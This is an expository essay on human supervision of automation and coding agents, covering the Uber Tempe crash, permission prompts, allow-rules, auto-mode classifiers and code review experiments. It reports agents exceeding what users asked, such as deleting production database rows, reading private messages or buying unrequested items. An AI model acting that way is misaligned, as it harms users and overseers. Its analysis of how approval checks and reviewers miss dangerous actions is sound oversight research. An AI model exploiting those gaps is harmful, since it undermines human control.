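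An experiment could settle whether oversight itself or delegation causes the loss of readiness. Researchers could randomly assign developers to write code by hand, review everything an agent writes, or accept its code without reading it. After six months, all three groups would look for planted errors in unfamiliar code. If oversight itself is the cause, the reviewers should do worst. If delegation is the cause, the reviewers should do better than the developers who accepted everything.

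Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is fair, but the second could also weaken their evidence, because findings about how people use older tools may not apply to newer ones.

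Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for preserving skill are close to Bainbridge's. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time on every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and to alternate between assisted and unassisted work. Bainbridge noted that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training must teach general problem-solving as well as responses to known faults. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

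A developer who gets twice as much done with an agent would lose only 5 percent of their output by practicing without it one day in ten. Nobody has established whether that is enough to keep a skill, and for someone who never learned the skill, practicing without the agent may not help much unless they have a teacher.

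## The Tempe crash and the supervision of self-driving cars

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have to take over within seconds. On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video.

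### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system it was still developing. The system did all the driving on approved routes. Uber required operators to watch the road and the system, with their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez was on her second lap of an 11-mile loop. It was dark, but the road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

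| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Laser sensors switch between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is not in the car's path | Looking down |
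| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before any braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

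Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

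Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console before setting out. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but its data showed otherwise. She looked down toward the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance lasted about five seconds, during which the car travelled more than 300 feet.

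The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez had about one second. She had responded quickly to an alarm 19 minutes earlier, taking control within three seconds when the system was disengaging. The alarm before the crash sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

### The safeguards Uber removed

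Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory braking on and no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, a standard Volvo XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly. Uber had switched off the kind of fast automatic response that Bainbridge thought such emergencies require, and relied on a person instead.

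In September and October 2017, Uber went from two operators in each car to one. Until then, a second person had sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, noting unusual events. A tablet made the note-taking simpler, and combining the jobs let Uber run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and left no one else to spot a hazard or remind the driver of her responsibilities. Losing a colleague probably mattered more in this crash than the extra work. Vasquez did not use the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, but she might not have streamed a television show if a colleague had been beside her.

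The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective measures against it. Uber banned phones and filmed operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The checks weren't systematic, so we can't tell from them how common phone use was, but Uber had evidence of the problem before the crash. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the previous quarter.

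The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and several facts are consistent with that. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, and she had put the phone in place before the trip, so a decline in attention during the drive can't be the main explanation. But she could have watched television out of boredom even if she had not trusted the car, and an accident investigation has no comparison group to show whether complacency was the cause.

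The safety driver checked the road far less than the risk warranted. Moray and Inagaki were right that a good supervisor with several tasks must sometimes look elsewhere, but a supervisor who has two to four seconds to prevent a death can't justify looking away for 26 seconds, least of all for a task that isn't part of the job.

### Who carried the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and handling of complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood.

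Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, Shepardson reported for Reuters. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the original charge carried at least a year in prison and that her offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Uber faced no criminal charges, according to *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023), an article on the website of the radio show Armstrong & Getty. It quotes the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, as saying that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology the car has.

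The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future accidents and does not assign legal fault. The prosecution concerned one person's conduct, which video and phone records documented in detail. Vasquez had broken a rule that Uber covered in training, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. But Uber had delayed the braking, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second operator.

The case shows that a supervisor can bear the entire criminal penalty for an accident that a company's decisions made more likely, though not how often this happens. Punishing supervisors also looks like a weak safeguard, because some of Uber's operators used their phones even though they already risked losing their jobs.

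### Looking is not the same as being ready

If Vasquez had put her phone away, she would probably have seen Herzberg, but it is less certain that she would have braked in time. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking straight at it.

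Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. Someone driving by hand who sees an obstacle only has to decide how to avoid it, but someone supervising automation must also judge whether the car is about to avoid it. Until the car would normally brake, it behaves the same whether or not it has detected the obstacle.

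Suppose an obstacle appears four seconds ahead of a car travelling at 44 mph, and the automation normally starts braking when an obstacle is 2.5 seconds away but this time fails to. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 0.92 g, the rate that police calculated for the Tempe car. If the driver reacts as soon as the obstacle appears, the car stops about 90 feet short of it. If the driver reacts only when the automation should have started braking, the car hits the obstacle at about 13 mph. If the driver waits another half second to be sure the automation won't brake, the car hits it at about 32 mph. An eye tracker could record the same steady gaze in all three cases.

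A driver can be fully aware of an obstacle and still be wrong about what the car will do. This differs from the failure in the spacecraft experiments, where some students opened the right readings without taking them in.

The 28 percent may not apply directly to ordinary roads. Some drivers may have thought it was safe to run over a bag, and people on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt. But someone who has used the same automation for months may expect even more of it than someone who has used it for half an hour.

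### Monitoring the supervisor's attention

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera that monitored whether the driver was watching the road. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

A chime might have come too late to help during Vasquez's final glance, which lasted about five seconds. A report could have been more useful, since her longest glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash. If someone had reviewed the report promptly, there would have been time to call her and stop the test. Knowing that a supervisor would see the video might also have discouraged her from watching the show at all.

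After a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had already asked six manufacturers of partly automated cars to find better ways to sense whether ordinary drivers were engaged and to alert them when they weren't. It later said that Uber's second operator and new camera began to address the failures of oversight in Tempe.

The test-track results suggest that such monitoring has limits. A camera can detect a driver who is watching a phone, and a reminder can bring that driver's eyes back to the road. But neither cameras nor sensors that check for hands on the wheel can detect a driver who is watching the road and wrongly expects the car to brake. Victor and colleagues therefore recommend designing automation that either does not rely on the driver or leaves the driver in no doubt about their role.

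Another approach is to reverse the roles. De Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology argue that people are probably not suited to supervising today's driving automation. For a simulator study with 91 participants, they built a system in which the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. They suggest not announcing when this backup is active, so that drivers don't come to rely on it.

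The arrangement spares people from watching a machine that rarely fails, but they have to do the driving themselves. The software equivalent would be a developer who writes the code while an agent looks for mistakes. The developer would stay familiar with the work but miss out on much of the time an agent could save.

### Watch mode

OpenAI applied the idea of compulsory supervision to Operator, an agent that used a web browser to carry out tasks for people. *Introducing Operator* describes a "watch mode" that required close supervision on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, so that users could catch mistakes. Operator was also supposed to ask for approval before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to decline some sensitive tasks, including banking transactions.

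OpenAI kept watch mode when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in 2025. That July, it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with a research tool and a command line. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI built on Operator's safety controls. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still list watch mode as an example of human oversight, but they take the example from Operator's original documentation. These sources don't establish whether OpenAI's current agents still have watch mode.

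OpenAI's published evaluation of the o3 version tested a different safeguard, the agent's requests for confirmation. The agent asked for confirmation 94 percent of the time overall, compared with 92 percent for the previous model, and every time for financial transactions in the test. These figures measure how reliably the agent asks for approval, not whether a person required to watch it would notice a mistake and stop it.

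A test of watch mode could plant mistakes in an agent's work on an email site, such as a message addressed to the wrong person, and compare how many users stopped with watch mode on and off. Measuring how long users had the page open, or even how long they looked at it, wouldn't be enough, because neither shows that they were ready to act. Half of the planted mistakes could be kinds the agent usually avoids. If users caught fewer of those, that would suggest that they were relying on the automation to avoid them, like the drivers on the test track.

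### Seconds to respond

Few supervisors face conditions as severe as those in Tempe. Even an attentive driver had at most four seconds to react, the car kept moving while she worked out what was wrong, and nobody could undo the collision. Someone watching an agent work in an email account can briefly face similar conditions, because the agent may send a message before the user finishes reading it, and the user may not be able to get it back. However, unlike a car travelling at 44 mph, an agent can stop before it sends the message and wait for as long as the user needs to read it.

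## Approving an agent's commands one at a time

A permission prompt gives the supervisor that time because the agent waits for an answer, so this ought to be the easiest of the three supervisory jobs. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people do it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for an experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that approves actions in auto mode.

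The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so both blocked the other 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
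| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier blocked alone. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. At their overall rate they would have blocked about 16, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous, and a second check adds less when both checkers tend to miss the same things.

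A supervisor who caught 60 percent of the 116 would have raised the total to nearly 96 percent, so the half point doesn't measure how much people can add in general.

### Most misses came before any decline

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

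The rate at which testers blocked dangerous commands fell steeply, but its low starting level accounts for far more of the misses. Testers missed 83 percent of these commands even early on. If they had kept blocking 17 percent throughout, they would have approved about 874 instead of 910, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the misses.

The vigilance decrement is therefore a poor explanation for most of the result. It could explain some of the later fall if testers' attention lapsed more often as time passed. But a tester who has answered more prompts has usually also worked longer, so we can't separate the effect of time from that of repetition using the published figures.

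Low prevalence fits the starting level better. Each tester saw one planted command among what may have been dozens of harmless ones. By the calculation used for baggage screeners, if one command in 50 were dangerous, someone with a sensitivity of 2 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad would block only 17 percent of the dangerous ones.

Two other experiments used much higher rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and office tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious.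 The table shows the groups that approved or rejected each action themselves, using ordinary prompts.

| | People | Bad requests | Bad requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |

People blocked a far larger share of bad requests when such requests were common, as the prevalence effect predicts. But the studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and what counted as a bad request. For example, Yan's study counted the assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight as a bad request, though many users would welcome the call, and 30 of the 34 participants allowed it. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68 percent of the bad requests.

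A comparison within Yan's study gives less support to prevalence as an explanation. For another 44 people, a model approved eight of the actions and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven that went too far. Bad requests made up 70 percent of the prompts these people saw, compared with 39 percent for those who decided everything. If prevalence mattered, they should have blocked more, but they blocked 54 percent instead of 60, even though they spent an average of about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. The difference in blocking is small and may be due to chance, or they may have assumed that the model had already removed the worst requests.

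### Habituation

People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. Psychologists call this *habituation*. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends mainly on repetition, and it can carry over from one day to the next. It could explain both the testers' decline and their low starting level, because professional testers have probably dismissed thousands of dialog boxes before any experiment begins.

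Security warnings in web browsers are a close precedent, since they also interrupt people trying to do something else. In their survey of this research, Hossain and colleagues cite a large field study in which Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that how well browser warnings work depends strongly on their design. They also cite a field experiment in which Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people tended to accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate.

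These results suggest that people recognise the type of dialog and answer it before reading what is different about this one. Anthropic's testers faced the same difficulty, because the dangerous command arrived in a prompt that otherwise looked like all the others. If habituation is the main cause, a dangerous command should be easier to catch in a prompt with an unfamiliar layout, but if declining vigilance is, a short break should help more. Nobody appears to have compared these remedies for permission prompts.

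There is some evidence of a similar change over months in a different job, reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from coding agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who did this repeatedly. They approved 30.1 percent of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second. The number of comments they left on the code fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

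Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as an explanation because they expect a reviewer with justified trust to approve more while inspecting just as closely. That expectation is doubtful, because Moray and Inagaki's ideal supervisor checks less when errors become rarer. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean less reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved.

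### What the testers had at stake

Low stakes, rather than inattention, may also explain the 13.6 percent. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a command that wipes a disk does little harm in an environment that exists only for a study. A tester who understood the command and approved it anyway may have judged the risk correctly. Developers who could lose their own work have more reason to refuse.

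Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands, so the blocking rates can't show which was better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both kinds of error for an earlier test of the classifier. It blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier therefore didn't get its results by blocking nearly everything. There are no matching figures for the testers.

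Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, testers who approve everything unread probably get through more prompts, so the late group might have included a larger share of careless people from the start. The rate could then fall from 17 percent to 5 without any individual becoming less careful.

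Finally, Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Nobody outside the company appears to have done one. The closest substitutes are the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. In both, people also approved many requests they should have refused, but neither experiment found a failure rate near 86 percent.

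Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. It found serious ones, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however carefully people read the prompts.

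The advice is compatible with the fact that the company's testers missed 86 percent of dangerous commands. Sitting down to examine one important change is a different job from answering a sixtieth prompt in the middle of another task.

### Why 97 percent approval proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article; the earlier article put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

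The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how careful a supervisor is, because careful and careless supervisors can have the same rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are harmless but not what the user wanted. A careful supervisor refuses only those 30. Another supervisor refuses 30 at random without reading any, and will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97 percent of the commands. The only way to distinguish them is to check which commands they refused, for example with Anthropic's planted prompt.

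Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. Doctors override many of the warnings, and researchers call the loss of attention to them alert fatigue. But an override can also be correct, since a doctor may already know about an interaction and be monitoring the patient for it. If only 5 alerts in 100 should change a prescription, a doctor who judges every alert perfectly overrides 95, while a doctor who reads none overrides 100, and the difference is hardly noticeable in a hospital's statistics. A hospital that wanted to reduce its override rate might do better to remove useless alerts than to tell doctors to be more careful.

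Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual commands, so they are willing to say no. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a single command, and users often reject one just to ask for a revision. The gap would therefore exist even if users read both with equal care. It does suggest that users find more to decide when they review a plan, because they have to consider what they want done.

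Refusals have also fallen by more than half since Anthropic reported a 93 percent approval rate, from 7 percent to 3 percent, if the two figures are comparable. Users may have stopped reading the commands, or the agent may be proposing fewer unwanted ones, and the published rates are consistent with both explanations.

Developers' reports of their own habits are more direct evidence of approval without scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They concentrated on the code, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace there.

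Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, said they approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, so this doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Wu and colleagues did not set out to recruit a representative sample.

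Even careful developers may approve a command for reasons other than agreeing with it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. Time pressure also affected how closely they looked, and Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

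### Rules that replace the question

That warning matters because developers can turn an approval into a standing permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file write and every command in the shell, the program that runs text commands. To reduce interruptions, a user can write an *allow-rule*, which lets the agent run a given type of command without asking.

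By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users who have effectively given the agent free use of the shell could be nearly half or about a quarter.

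Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. If rules let 150 of an agent's 200 daily commands through and the user approves 97 percent of the other 50, the user refuses less than 1 percent of all commands.

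An allow-rule can be a sensible response to useless prompts. A developer who has approved the same code formatter 80 times learns nothing from another request, and removing it leaves more attention for the rest. But the rule becomes a problem when it covers more than the cases it was created for. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this trade-off in its survey of approval systems, in which always-allow choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

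People who set rules in advance may instead choose to be asked. In a third group in Yan's experiment, 35 people each set four rules, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They had not yet seen the day's prompts, whereas a developer usually writes an allow-rule after being interrupted many times.

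When they had postponed a decision until the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went too far, compared with 40 percent among people who had no rules and decided on every action. Overall they blocked about 40 percent of those actions, and the 16 "never" rules accounted for nearly a third of the blocks. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, so they looked less closely afterwards. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

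### What a command leaves out

A supervisor who reads every word of an approval prompt may still not learn what the command will do. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports analysed in that paper. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups.

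Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the supervisor no reason to refuse.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence, stating for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The last column gives d′, calculated from the pooled results by counting each blocked malicious request as a hit and each blocked legitimate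 request as a false alarm.

| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| Instructions and log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| Consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

People with more information refused slightly more legitimate requests, but they also got better at telling them from violations. Most of the improvement came from adding the facts. The difference between the last two prompts may be due to chance, since only 20 people used each one. The last prompt did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

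The better prompt takes twice as long to answer as the short one. For a developer who answers 200 prompts a day, that adds about 56 minutes. If one command in 1,000 is damaging and the improvement carries over, the developer catches one more damaging command every 16 working days, after spending about 15 extra hours on prompts. That is worthwhile only if the average damaging command does more than 15 hours' worth of damage. If the software could show the fuller prompt only for the 20 riskiest commands each day, and those included all the damaging ones, each additional catch would take an hour and a half. Hossain and colleagues caution that half of the requests in their study were malicious and that habituation may be the greater problem when violations are rare, so the benefit could be smaller.

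When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Reversibility would reduce the work of approval most directly. A developer who can restore a deleted file in a few seconds has little reason to study the command that deletes it, and can save the 33 seconds for commands with permanent effects.

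## Reviewing an agent's finished work

A developer who reviews finished code has more time than someone answering a permission prompt and can run the code as well as read it, which should make errors easier to find. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people use these advantages in an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

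In every task, the agent wrote one small piece of code directly into the file. The participant could read it, change it, run it on any input or ask the agent about it. Before submitting the work, they had to pass a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, its code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining task, the code had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second round.

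Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round (27.8 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking a reviewer "Are you sure?" would reveal little.

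Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would reveal more. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they resolved. They seem to have known when they had checked more than usual without knowing whether they had checked enough. Across all participants, tasks took 10.8 minutes when the defect was resolved and 5.8 minutes when it was missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so five more minutes would not necessarily have been enough to resolve the missed defects.

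One task in three had a silent defect, which is probably far more than most developers encounter at work. The prevalence effect suggests that developers would miss a larger share of these defects when they are rarer. But the participants also had little at stake, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of each session to work out how far participants got in each of the 43 cases they missed.

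| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant did more than the experiment required. The most common problem was that the extra work could not have revealed the defect. For instance, participants reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to check its own code.

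In the billing task, the code had to add up a member's charges, some of which were approved, refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Suppose a reviewer tries three inputs.

| Input | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $15 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

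A reviewer could run the first two tests repeatedly and see nothing wrong. The second looks careful because it goes beyond the simplest case. Only an input with a refund exposes the defect, and to choose that input the reviewer has to suspect that refunds are the problem.

Billing was still the easiest of the six tasks, and 9 of 12 people resolved its defect. Refunds may have been easier to think of because they were one of the three kinds of charge in the task. Only 1 of 12 resolved the defect in the hardest task, where the code had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Because results varied so much between tasks, the overall figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

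### Failing to look and failing to evaluate

A supervisor can miss an error by not looking at it, as the operator of the Uber car did when she watched her phone, or by looking at it without realising that it is an error. Classic vigilance tasks hardly test the second kind of failure. Anyone paying attention to Mackworth's clock could usually tell a double jump from a single one, and anyone with nothing else to do could easily recognise the engine failures in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment.

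Code is different. The five people who misread their own evidence of a defect had the answer on the screen. The 23 generic checks involve both failures, because participants did look, but deciding where to look requires some idea of what could be wrong.

An experiment can measure evaluation more cleanly if participants don't have to search for anything. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers a series of short functions, each with one assertion written by a language model, and asked them whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. About half of the assertions were correct.

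Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 percent of the wrong ones as wrong, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Counting recognised wrong assertions as hits and rejected correct ones as false alarms, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6. In the experiment on approving an agent's requests, even the least informative prompt gave a d′ of 1.3.

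Telling people to be more suspicious would help very little when sensitivity is that low. To catch 84 percent of the wrong assertions, these programmers would also have had to reject about 65 percent of the correct ones. Wrong assertions were as common as correct ones, so neither rarity nor a high criterion can explain most of their difficulty.

One function was supposed to return the items that two lists had in common, listing each shared item once. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1, but the wrong assertion required two. Only 10 percent of people recognised that this assertion was wrong, and 92 percent accepted the correct one, so they could barely tell the two apart.

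Explanations in plain English didn't help, even when they were accurate, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted they would. People took about 20 seconds longer with an accurate explanation than with none. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion required made people more confident, but people judged only 54 percent of assertions correctly with them, compared with 63 percent without any explanation. That drop may be due to chance, but accuracy didn't improve to justify the extra confidence.

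In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They gave 11 wrong answers out of 50, seven of them based at least partly on an intuition that the assertion looked right or wrong. They did better when they could match each part of an assertion to a part of the function's description. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors could be harder to recognise.

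### After a visible failure

Complacency theory predicts that people check more carefully after a failure and that later successes gradually undo this effect. The programming experiment provides a small test, because participants encountered the visible failure at different points. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between.

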